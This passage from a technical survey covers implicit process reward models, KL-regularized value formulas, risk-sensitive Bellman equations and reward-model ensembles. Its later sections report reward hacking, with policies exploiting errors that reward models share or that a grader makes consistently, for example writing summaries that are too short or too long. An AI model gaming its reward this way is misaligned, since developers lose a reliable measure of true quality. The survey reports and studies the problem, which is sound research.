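Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 mathematics problems, sampled eight answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked the final results. They trained their implicit PRMs from the same Llama model with β = 0.05, chosen by experiment. To compare them fairly with Math-Shepherd, they reimplemented it on the same data.

The test was best-of-N selection on MATH-500. A generator writes N answers, the PRM scores every step, and the answer with the highest minimum step score is selected. NCA and KTO in the table are two other training losses. The final column averages over all three generators and N = 4, 16 and 64.

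| PRM | Mistral 7B, N = 64 | Llama 3.1 8B, N = 64 | Llama 3.1 70B, N = 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | – |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0% | 55.2% | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 45.7% |

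On average, the DPO version beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 percentage points and the cross-entropy version beat it by only 0.6, while the KTO version did worse than Math-Shepherd. But Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as many operations as the cross-entropy version to collect the data and train the model. The cross-entropy version also improved all three generators when trained on only one answer per problem.

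Using an implicit PRM takes more computation, because both π_φ and π_ref must score each answer. This added about 50% to the total time of best-of-N selection with the Mistral generator and 10% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Dropping π_ref from the score saved this time without reducing accuracy. Yuan and colleagues note that the proposition still holds with a uniform reference distribution, whose constant cancels when comparing scores. However, the constant is added once per token, so it cancels only between texts of the same length. Selecting answers by the untrained Llama model's log-probabilities alone gave an average accuracy of 45.8%. A score can therefore do well in this test even if q is not the optimistic formula for the original reference policy.

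Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training did not improve the average, which went from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy and that there may be a better way to use them.

A further test shows that r_φ can differ greatly from correctness. When π_φ itself solved the MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8% with DPO and 28.6% with cross-entropy. Only KTO, which produced the worst PRM, raised accuracy, to 46.6%. Because π_φ is π_ref tilted towards r_φ, it would succeed more often than π_ref if correct answers always had higher rewards. If the success rate on a single problem fell from 45.2% to 25.8%, the average of exp(r_φ/β) over π_ref's wrong answers would have to be 2.4 times its average over the correct ones. Rare wrong answers with very high rewards could cause this even if the model ranks typical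 answers well.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with a small added output layer that produces the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how well DPO generalizes to new kinds of data compared with learning from an explicit reward.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same human preferences, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on new examples from the training source, and in more than 90% on data from other sources. Across five such changes of source, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

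*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) attributes the difference to how much each model's score depends on wording. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit model's score comes from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer, and raising the probability of one word leaves less for the alternatives, including its synonyms.

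In a controlled test, they trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones chose correctly only 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

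Tests on larger datasets, averaged over six models, gave these accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
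| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were worse when the wording changed but clearly better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues also argue that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a common explanation. They trained one to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It was right on 99.3% of new examples but produced no correct cycles. So π_φ can be a useful judge even though it became less accurate at solving problems.

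These experiments scored whole answers, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs, both called EurusPRM, on individual steps. They used ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The EurusPRMs scored 31.2 and 31.3, about the same as the original Math-Shepherd model's 31.5. A PRM trained on human step labels scored 56.5. In best-of-8 selection, the EurusPRMs averaged 61.6% and 62.0%, below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. The models differ in training data and starting point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the implicit reward.

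Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also question best-of-N selection as a test of PRMs, because it rewards correct final answers even when the reasoning is flawed. The EurusPRMs and the original Math-Shepherd model each gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of answers. That step usually contains the final result, so these PRMs work largely as outcome reward models.

### Training on every prefix

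In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness on steps to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total log ratio of a finished answer, but a PRM uses the partial sums. In the two-token example, π_φ can give "factor, 12" a probability of 0.72 as either 0.75 × 0.96 or 0.96 × 0.75. The finished answer gets the same reward either way, but the value of "factor" is 0.203 in the first case and 0.326 in the second.

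Proposition 3.1 does not remove this ambiguity in practice. If training determined the rewards of all possible answers, it would also determine every prefix sum. But with eight answers per problem, most continuations never appear in the data, so their rewards depend on how the network generalizes.

Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log ratio but trains it at every token. It divides the prefix sum by the number of tokens so far and is trained with cross-entropy to predict from this average whether the finished answer was correct. A margin pushes the scores of successful and failed answers further apart. Without the margin, and with unfiltered data, the ideal prediction would be the probability that the policy that generated the training answers succeeds from that point. This probability is a plain mean, whereas Yuan and colleagues' prefix sum is an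 exponential average of r_φ.

A language model cannot always represent this target, because its probabilities must sum to one. Suppose every first token leads to success 20% of the time. Each token's ideal score is then log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. At β = 10, the value Gao and colleagues use, every token would need 0.87 times its reference probability, so the probabilities would sum to only 0.87. Their training data contain one correct and one wrong answer per prompt, which eases this problem by making success and failure equally common. They accordingly describe the output as a score that separates good prefixes from bad ones, not as a calibrated probability.

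The comparison between IPVRM and the implicit PRM covered four models, and both reward models were trained on answers from the same fine-tuned policy. The best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics tests.

| Model | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1% | 28.1% | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 42.2 | 45.6 |
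| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 8.6% | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3% | 20.7% | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The gains in finding errors are much larger than those in selecting answers. Part of this improvement may come from better robustness to format, since ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training answers. IPVRM also beat Q-RM, a strong explicit model, on all four ProcessBench subsets, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The log ratio can therefore work well for individual steps if training constrains it at those steps.

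Giving later tokens more weight in training improved best-of-N selection, while giving earlier tokens more weight improved ProcessBench scores for the two models Gao and colleagues tested.

IPVRM's labels are still noisy, since a prefix with a mistake counts as successful if the answer later recovers. The change in value from one token to the next is weaker evidence of success than the value itself. Gao and colleagues cut answers at random points, tried five possible next tokens at each and completed the answers. Across 2,500 branches, prefix values predicted correctness moderately well, with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in value from a single token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. They still use these changes as a local signal in reinforcement learning, but not as estimates of how much a token alters the chance of success.

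## Environments with random outcomes

When a language model writes an answer without outside help, its own tokens determine everything that follows. In other environments, the outcome also depends on chance. A robot may slip, a search engine may return different pages on different days, and a user may reply in many ways. The same actions can then earn different rewards, in which case the optimistic formula overestimates V* and the pessimistic formula underestimates it.

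### A sure reward and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reference policy π_ref picks each option half the time, and β = 0.25. Both options have a mean of 0.5, so no policy can raise the expected reward, and any change from π_ref adds a KL penalty. The optimized policy π* is therefore π_ref, and V* is 0.5.

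Someone who sees only the total rewards finds that a quarter of the rollouts earn 0, half earn 0.5 and a quarter earn 1. The exponentials exp(r/β) are 1, 7.389 and 54.598, with an average of 17.594, so the optimistic formula gives 0.25 × log 17.594 = 0.717. The pessimistic formula uses the average of exp(−r/β), which is 0.322, and gives −0.25 × log 0.322 = 0.283. The two policies are identical, so the disagreement cannot come from using the wrong rollouts.

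The proof of the two-formula identity relied on π* making each outcome exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as π_ref does. For the gamble, π* would have to raise the odds of a win over a loss by a factor of 55. It can't do this, because a policy can only change how often it gambles and the coin's odds are fixed.

### Two Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the states that may follow it. Zhou and colleagues give the version for the KL-regularized objective, the soft Bellman equation:

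Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(Q*(s, a)/β)].

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The exponential average covers only the actions, which the policy controls. The average over next states is a plain mean. The risk-sensitive Bellman equation takes an exponential average there too:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)].

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study this recursion for agents that have no KL penalty. Exponentiating both sides gives what they call the exponential Bellman equation,

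exp(Q(s, a)/β) = E[exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/β)],

in which rewards multiply instead of adding. With a reference policy choosing the actions, working back from the last step turns the whole recursion into a single average of exp(R/β), where R is the total reward of a rollout. The optimistic formula therefore always solves the risk-sensitive equation. It also gives V* when each action leads to exactly one next state, because the plain and exponential averages over a single state are the same.

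For this reason, Zhou and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in the theorem that lets Q♯ compute V* from the distribution of the reference policy's rewards. Without that assumption, the distribution does not always determine V*. Suppose a different reference policy chooses directly among guaranteed rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its rewards have the same distribution as in the gamble, but here V* really is 0.717, because training can make the reward of 1 more frequent.

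In the gamble example, the soft equation gives both options a value of 0.5, while the risk-sensitive equation gives the coin toss 0.831. An agent that follows the risk-sensitive values chooses the coin toss 79% of the time. Its mean reward is still 0.5, but a KL penalty of 0.045 lowers its score to 0.455, below the reference policy's 0.5.

### Skill and luck

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, isolate the effect of chance in a single term. Call V*(s′) − E[V*(s′)] the luck of a step: the value of the state that actually followed, minus the mean over the states that could have followed. Adding up the soft Bellman equation along a rollout, without discounting, gives

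R − β log(π*/π_ref) = V* + L,

where the log ratio covers all the actions and L is the total luck. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits ordinary returns in a similar way, into an average value, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of "nature", an imaginary second player who chooses the next state. In the gamble, L is 0.5 after a win, −0.5 after a loss and 0 for the sure reward.

Luck averages to zero under every policy, so a policy's mean regularized return is still V* minus β times its KL divergence from π*, now measured between distributions over whole trajectories, as Liu also notes. Mean reward minus the KL penalty is still a lower bound on V*, however random the environment.

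The exponentials do not average out in this way. Substituting for R in the two formulas gives

β log E_ref[exp(R/β)] = V* + β log E_π*[exp(L/β)]

−β log E_π*[exp(−R/β)] = V* − β log E_ref[exp(−L/β)].

The added logarithms are both nonnegative by Jensen's inequality, so with complete averages the optimistic formula on reference rollouts is never below V*, and the pessimistic formula on optimized rollouts is never above it. In the gamble, each differs from V* by 0.217. When luck is small compared with β, the gap between the formulas is roughly the sum of the variances of L under π* and π_ref, divided by 2β.

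Random outcomes also cause a problem for AGRO, which trains a policy to reduce the variance of its regularized returns. In the gamble, π* has a variance of 0.125, all due to the coin, while a policy that gambles only 10% of the time has a variance of 0.052. Reducing the variance would therefore push the policy towards the sure reward, although the regularized objective does not favour it.

### Interpreting a gap between the formulas

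Suppose a developer applies the optimistic formula to reference rollouts and the pessimistic formula to rollouts from the trained policy, and the optimistic result is clearly higher. Either randomness in the environment or incomplete training would explain the gap. For the earlier prompt with a 20% success rate, the only randomness was in the policy's choice of answer, yet the pessimistic formula gave about half of V* for the policy halfway along the path to π*.

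Agreement between the formulas is not conclusive either. A policy that has moved too far towards reward raises the pessimistic result, which could cancel a gap caused by luck. Sampling bias also narrows the gap, because it makes the optimistic estimate too low and the pessimistic one too high.

A more direct test is to replay the same actions from the same starting point. Any change in the observations or the reward must then come from the environment, however well the policy was trained. For a noisy grader, this only requires grading the same answer twice.

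### The error in control as inference

The risk-sensitive equation often arises by accident from a method called control as inference. Levine (2018) explains the error and the remedy in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The method assigns each step an imaginary event, "optimality", with probability exp(r/β) given the state and action. Rewards must not exceed zero, which subtracting a constant can ensure. The method then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. This extends Cohen and colleagues' interpretation of V* as a log-probability of success to problems with many steps.

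In a deterministic environment, conditioning on optimality gives the soft-optimal policy. In a random one, it also changes the probabilities of chance events. In the example, given optimality, the agent probably chose to toss the coin, and if it did, the coin landed on 1 with probability 98%. This inference is sound for a past success, but an agent that has yet to toss a fair coin should not use it to decide what to do. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent can influence the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. The agent may then take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

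To remedy this, Levine holds the probabilities of the starting state and of every transition at their true values and optimizes only the policy. An ordinary average over next states then replaces the exponential average, which restores the soft Bellman equation. This is a form of variational inference that finds the distribution closest to the exact posterior among those that a policy could produce in the real environment. Levine concedes that the remedy is "a bit unsatisfying" because it gives up the simplicity of plain conditioning.

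Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, had already reported that directly applying Bayesian inference leads to risk-sensitive control. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects to the imaginary event itself, calling the exponential a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that researchers accepted because it was mathematically convenient in deterministic problems. It proposes inferring how likely the optimal policy is to visit each state and take each action, given what the agent knows about the environment.

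Training by imitation can produce the same error without exponentials. The Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward that followed, and users then ask it for a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that such methods can fail in a simple gambling environment even with unlimited data. In the example above, only winning gambles earn 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 would always gamble and earn 0.5 on average.

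Bhole and colleagues unite the soft and risk-sensitive equations in one family by weighting the KL penalties on actions and on transitions separately. The table shows this for the gamble. The penalty for changing the policy stays at 0.25 per nat, while the penalty for changing the coin's odds varies. In the last two rows, an opponent, not the agent, changes the odds.

| Who changes the coin | Price per nat | Value of the gamble | Chance of gambling | Overall value |
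|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.25 | 0.831 | 79% | 0.717 |
| Agent | 1 | 0.620 | 62% | 0.567 |
| Nobody | infinite | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 |
| Opponent | 1 | 0.380 | 38% | 0.447 |
| Opponent | 0.25 | 0.169 | 21% | 0.386 |

The optimistic formula corresponds to the top row, where the two coefficients are equal. Bhole and colleagues show that equal coefficients make the Bellman equation linear in the exponentiated values, so averaging over sampled trajectories solves it. This no longer works when the coefficients differ. To compute the soft value in a random environment, a developer has to separate the policy's choices from the environment's randomness at each step, which a list of total rewards does not allow.

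### How much data each equation requires

An exponential average over chance events can depend on events so rare that almost no sample contains them. Liu illustrates this with a "jackpot" problem. One action leads with a small probability q to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The other action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.25 at every step. The reference policy picks each action half the time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which gives an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps.

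When H = 40, β = 1.25 and q = e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million), the soft value of trying for the jackpot is close to zero, and the soft-optimal policy tries 0.04% of the time, the same as if the jackpot did not exist. The risk-sensitive values are 19.0 for the jackpot and 9.75 for the safe action, so a risk-sensitive agent tries for the jackpot 99.9% of the time, but it would almost never try if q were zero. To find the risk-sensitive policy, a learner therefore has to distinguish a probability of one in nine million from zero. Liu proves that with fewer than about three million samples per state and action, any estimate of the probability of trying is off by at least 0.3 on average in one of the two cases. In simulations with H/β up to 20, eight samples were enough to bring the soft policy's error below 0.1, while the risk-sensitive estimate stayed far from the truth until the sample size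 approached e^(H/(2β)).

Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, prove that this difficulty arises more generally. They apply the exponential average recursively, at every step. With discounting, this differs from applying it once to the total reward, and the single application can produce plans that the agent would later want to abandon. Their bounds cover risk-seeking and risk-averse agents, with no KL penalty on the policy. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, improve the upper bound. Liu's paper of November 2026 settles most of the corresponding question for the KL-regularized objective.

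All three papers assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. In the table, K is the number of state-action pairs, ε is the permitted error, β is the temperature, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expressions omit constants and logarithms and apply when ε is small.

| Problem | Bound | Number of samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive values | lower | K β² e^(H/β) / ε² | Mortensen and Talebi |
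| Risk-sensitive values | upper | K β² H² e^(2H/β) / ε² | Mortensen and Talebi |
| Risk-sensitive values | upper | K β² H² e^(H/β) / ε² | Bahrami and colleagues |
| KL-regularized policy | upper and lower | K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β}) | Liu |

For H = 20, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the risk-sensitive lower bound is about 50 billion samples per pair, compared with 80,000 for the KL-regularized problem. These figures are rough because they omit constants, but the ratio between them grows exponentially with H/β, which constants cannot offset. The new upper bound has the same exponential factor as the lower bound, so better algorithms can reduce the number of samples by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon.

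Fei and colleagues found a similar improvement for agents that have no simulator and must explore. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. Earlier analyses allowed the error to grow by a factor of up to e^(H/β) at each of H steps, or e^(H²/β) overall. In the exponential Bellman equation, the error grows at each step only by a factor of e^(r/β), where r is the reward at that step. Since the rewards add up to at most H, the product of these factors is at most e^(H/β). They also designed an exploration bonus that shrinks exponentially as fewer steps remain. Together these changes removed the factor e^(H²/β), which is about 10⁴³ for H = 10 and β = 1, from the regret bound. A factor exponential in H/β remains, and an earlier lower bound shows that some such factor is unavoidable.

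For the KL-regularized problem with ε below β, the best earlier guarantees grew with H⁵ or with 1/ε². Liu's bound grows with H³ and 1/ε. The H³ factor arises because a trajectory can return to the same random transition many times, so one estimation error counts repeatedly. In simulations on a small problem, the error constant grew as H^3.02 with such loops and as about H² in a version where no state could recur. Liu's results cover environments with known rewards that are small enough to list in a table, so they do not directly apply to a language model that has to generalize between conversations.

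Exponentials also cause numerical problems. Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict exponentiated values in CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole. Depending on the sign of the risk parameter, the estimates shrank almost to zero or grew by orders of magnitude, and training found an optimal policy for only one of the four parameter settings. When they had the network predict the logarithm instead and limited the size of the training updates, training succeeded for all four. The learned values were then close to those of a risk-neutral method, as expected in a deterministic task.

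### Deterministic and random settings for language models

In plain text generation, the environment is deterministic. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the next state is the text with that token added. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same model, with a reward only when the end-of-sequence token completes the answer. Token sampling is random, but this randomness comes from the policy, and training can change it, subject to the penalty set by β. If a fixed program checks the final answer, L is zero and the two-formula identity holds.

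*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that transitions stay deterministic when a model uses a tool, as long as the tool adds no randomness. A code interpreter usually adds none, because the same program produces the same output. Programs that use unseeded random numbers or read the clock are exceptions. Live web searches and time limits on a busy machine also add randomness.

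Xiong and colleagues developed a version of DPO for solving mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and it relies on deterministic tools. They add up the log ratios of the model's own tokens and leave out the interpreter's output, because that output has the same probability whichever policy wrote the code and so cancels from the ratio. Their training framework raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by 6.4 percentage points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on MATH, to 51.2%.

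Xiong and colleagues warn that the same loss is biased when a person or another language model writes the replies. If an assistant sends identical messages in two conversations and one user happens to be easier to satisfy, the difference in reward is luck, but the loss can attribute it only to the assistant's words. They suggest learning the soft values from the Bellman equation, estimating L for each conversation, and correcting the comparison by that amount. They leave this more complex method to future work.

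Noisy graders break the identity in the same way but are easier to correct. Suppose a grader passes every answer at random 10% of the time, so that V* is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimistic formula gives 0.770. Grading each answer ten times and averaging the grades before taking the exponential lowers this to 0.159, whereas averaging the exponentials of the individual grades would leave it at 0.770. Repeated grading does not help if the grader gives an answer the same wrong score every time, and a policy can learn to exploit such a consistent error.

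## Uncertain rewards, where the designer chooses the sign

Grading an answer repeatedly with the same reward model cannot reveal that model's consistent errors, but using other reward models might, because they may score the answer differently. The optimistic and pessimistic formulas can each combine the different scores into one by averaging over possible rewards for a single answer instead of over rollouts. The designer chooses which formula to use.

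### An effective reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace an answer's score with a probability distribution p over the rewards it might deserve. This distribution can come from an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ, for example, in their random seeds, with equal weight on each model's score. Training then uses the effective reward

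r̃(y) = ±β log E_p[exp(±r/β)].

Control as inference gives the plus sign when we average exp(r/β), the probability of the imaginary event, over p. We get the minus sign from the imaginary opponent behind the pessimistic formula, who here replaces p with a less favourable distribution and incurs a penalty of β per nat of divergence from p.

The KL-regularized objective requires neither sign, because it is linear in the reward and its expected value over p therefore depends only on the mean reward of each answer. The plus sign repeats the mistake that Levine described for chance events. It treats the policy as if it could choose which reward model is right, when it can choose only between answers. The reason for pessimism is instead that p may be wrong, and training tends to find answers whose reward p overestimates.

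### Mean, variance penalty and minimum

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had earlier tested three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from the pessimistic formula, which expands to

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and κ₃ is their third central moment, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. For large β only the mean remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if p is Gaussian. For small β, factor the lowest score m out of the average over K models:

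r̃ = m − β log((1/K) Σ exp(−(r_i − m)/β)).

As β → 0, the terms for scores above m vanish and the logarithm approaches a constant. Its product with β therefore goes to zero, which leaves the minimum.

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and all give answer B a score of 0.5. The mean for A is 0.6 and the variance is 0.18. Its effective reward depends on β as follows:

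| β | Pessimistic formula | Variance penalty | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.737 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | −0.300 | 0.859 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | −8.400 | 0.896 |

The effective reward of B is always 0.5, so the pessimistic formula ranks B above A once β falls slightly below 1. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, training on the mean makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, whereas training on the pessimistic formula makes B about 49 times as likely as A.

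The variance penalty at β = 0.1 pushes A's effective reward below the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because ensembles of three to ten models are too small to estimate the later terms. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The direct formula always gives a value within the range of the scores, but as with rollouts, that value is too high on average and so not pessimistic enough. For example, if one in five possible reward models would give A a low score, an ensemble of three has a 51% chance of containing none of those models.

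### The size of the penalty

Hahami and colleagues give only an illustration with ten hypothetical scores and report no experiments, so the evidence comes from earlier work. Coste and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences generated by a much larger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

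In best-of-N selection with flipped labels, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over single models. Selecting by the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimization, where the gold score fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. Using the minimum or a variance penalty avoided this. In PPO training, these two methods also needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 to avoid it, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

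These experiments do not support setting λ = 1/(2β). With a KL coefficient of 0.01, that rule gives λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 for PPO. A λ of 0.1 corresponds to an opponent whose KL penalty is 5 units of reward per nat, 500 times the policy's. Hahami and colleagues set the two penalties equal "for simplicity" and acknowledge that they can differ. They also suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

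Differences in scale between the reward models can also distort the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training on pairwise preferences leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt. If we add 1 to the third model's scores in the example, the three models' scores become 0.9, 0.9 and 1 for A, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for B. The mean still favours A by 0.1, but the models now appear to disagree about B, and the minimum now favours A.

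Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the rewards in each pair centred on zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) computes rewards from the log ratios of several policies, subtracts a baseline for each prompt, and then takes the minimum.

### Errors that every model shares

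No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no one can even detect such an error from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality were 0.3 lower and every model overrated it by 0.3 more, all the scores would stay the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a checked solution.

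Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that when a policy is trained on an ensemble's mean, independent errors cancel as the ensemble grows. The policy's true reward then approaches that of a policy optimized for the models' shared average, including any shared bias. A low temperature magnifies this bias exponentially. At β = 0.1, overrating one answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored answer by e⁵, or about 148.

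Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those with a common pretrained model, and the minimum did worse than the other rules. But even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some errors, and policies exploited them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long.

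In a test by Afrin and Shihab, five judges were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single judge gave 7.5% and overrated the selected answers more than the mean did. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could not detect small differences between the rules.

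### Optimism as a reason to explore

An agent that can gather more data has a reason to choose the opposite sign. If it tries an action with an uncertain value, it learns whether the action is good, and it can use that knowledge in every later episode. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bases a pessimistic correction for best-of-N selection on random network distillation, a technique for encouraging exploration.

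O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, builds an exploration method, K-learning, on the optimistic formula. The agent has a posterior distribution over the unknown environment, and therefore over Q*(s, a), which here is the ordinary optimal value of an action, with no KL penalty. It summarizes this distribution by the certainty equivalent

τ log E[exp(Q*(s, a)/τ)],

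where the average runs over the agent's beliefs and τ is a temperature. For a Gaussian belief this is μ + σ²/(2τ). The agent then picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of this value divided by τ.

Suppose τ = 0.2, a familiar action has an estimated value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The certainty equivalents are 0.506 and 0.625, so the agent tries the unfamiliar action 64% of the time. If experience confirms the estimate of 0.4 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.05, this share falls to 38%.

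With many steps, the posterior over Q* is too complicated to compute directly. K-learning therefore works back from the last step with a Bellman equation whose solution, the K-values, is never below the certainty equivalents. For an episode of L steps, with reward noise σ, the equation at step l is

K_l(s, a) = E[reward] + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τn) + E[τ log Σ exp(K_{l+1}(s′, a′)/τ)],

where n is the number of earlier visits to the state-action pair (at least 1), the sum runs over the next actions a′, and the outer expectations use the agent's average beliefs. The second term is the bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gains experience.

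K-learning either lowers the temperature on a schedule, roughly as 1/√t after t episodes, or chooses it in each episode to give the tightest upper bound on the optimal value. With S states, A actions, episodes of L steps and T steps in total, O'Donoghue proves that the expected regret grows at most as L^(3/2)·√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step tends to zero. The bound is within a factor of √L of the best possible rate, but the proof assumes a suitable prior and a problem small enough to list in a table.

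The last term of the equation, a soft maximum over actions, also appears in soft Q-learning, which has no bonus for uncertainty. O'Donoghue compared K-learning with soft Q-learning on DeepSea, a grid where the agent moves down one row per step and reaches the only real reward by going right every time. Soft Q-learning solved grids only up to size 14 within 100,000 episodes, while K-learning was consistently collecting the reward on a grid of size 50 after 1,000. Exponentials over actions make behaviour more random, but only the average over beliefs directs the agent towards what it has not yet tried.

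A follow-up, *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023), treats the choice of the temperature τ as a game. One player improves the policy under the optimistic values, while the other adjusts τ to make those values as low as possible. The regret is at most τ times the policy's KL divergence from the best optimistic policy, plus the amount by which the optimistic value exceeds the policy's expected value. This version trains neural networks directly and improved results on DeepSea and Atari games.

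### One optimistic and one pessimistic actor

Robot-control methods often need both optimism and pessimism. In an actor-critic method, a critic network estimates the value of actions, and an actor network learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates, so popular methods train two critics and use the lower estimate, which equals the mean of the two estimates minus their standard deviation.

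In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan (2025) interpret this pessimism as exponential utility over the critics' estimates. The match is approximate because their derived penalty is proportional to the variance, while the algorithms subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. Doubling the critics' disagreement therefore quadruples the first penalty but only doubles the second. The limit derived by Hahami and colleagues gives an exact link, since the pessimistic formula becomes the minimum as β → 0.

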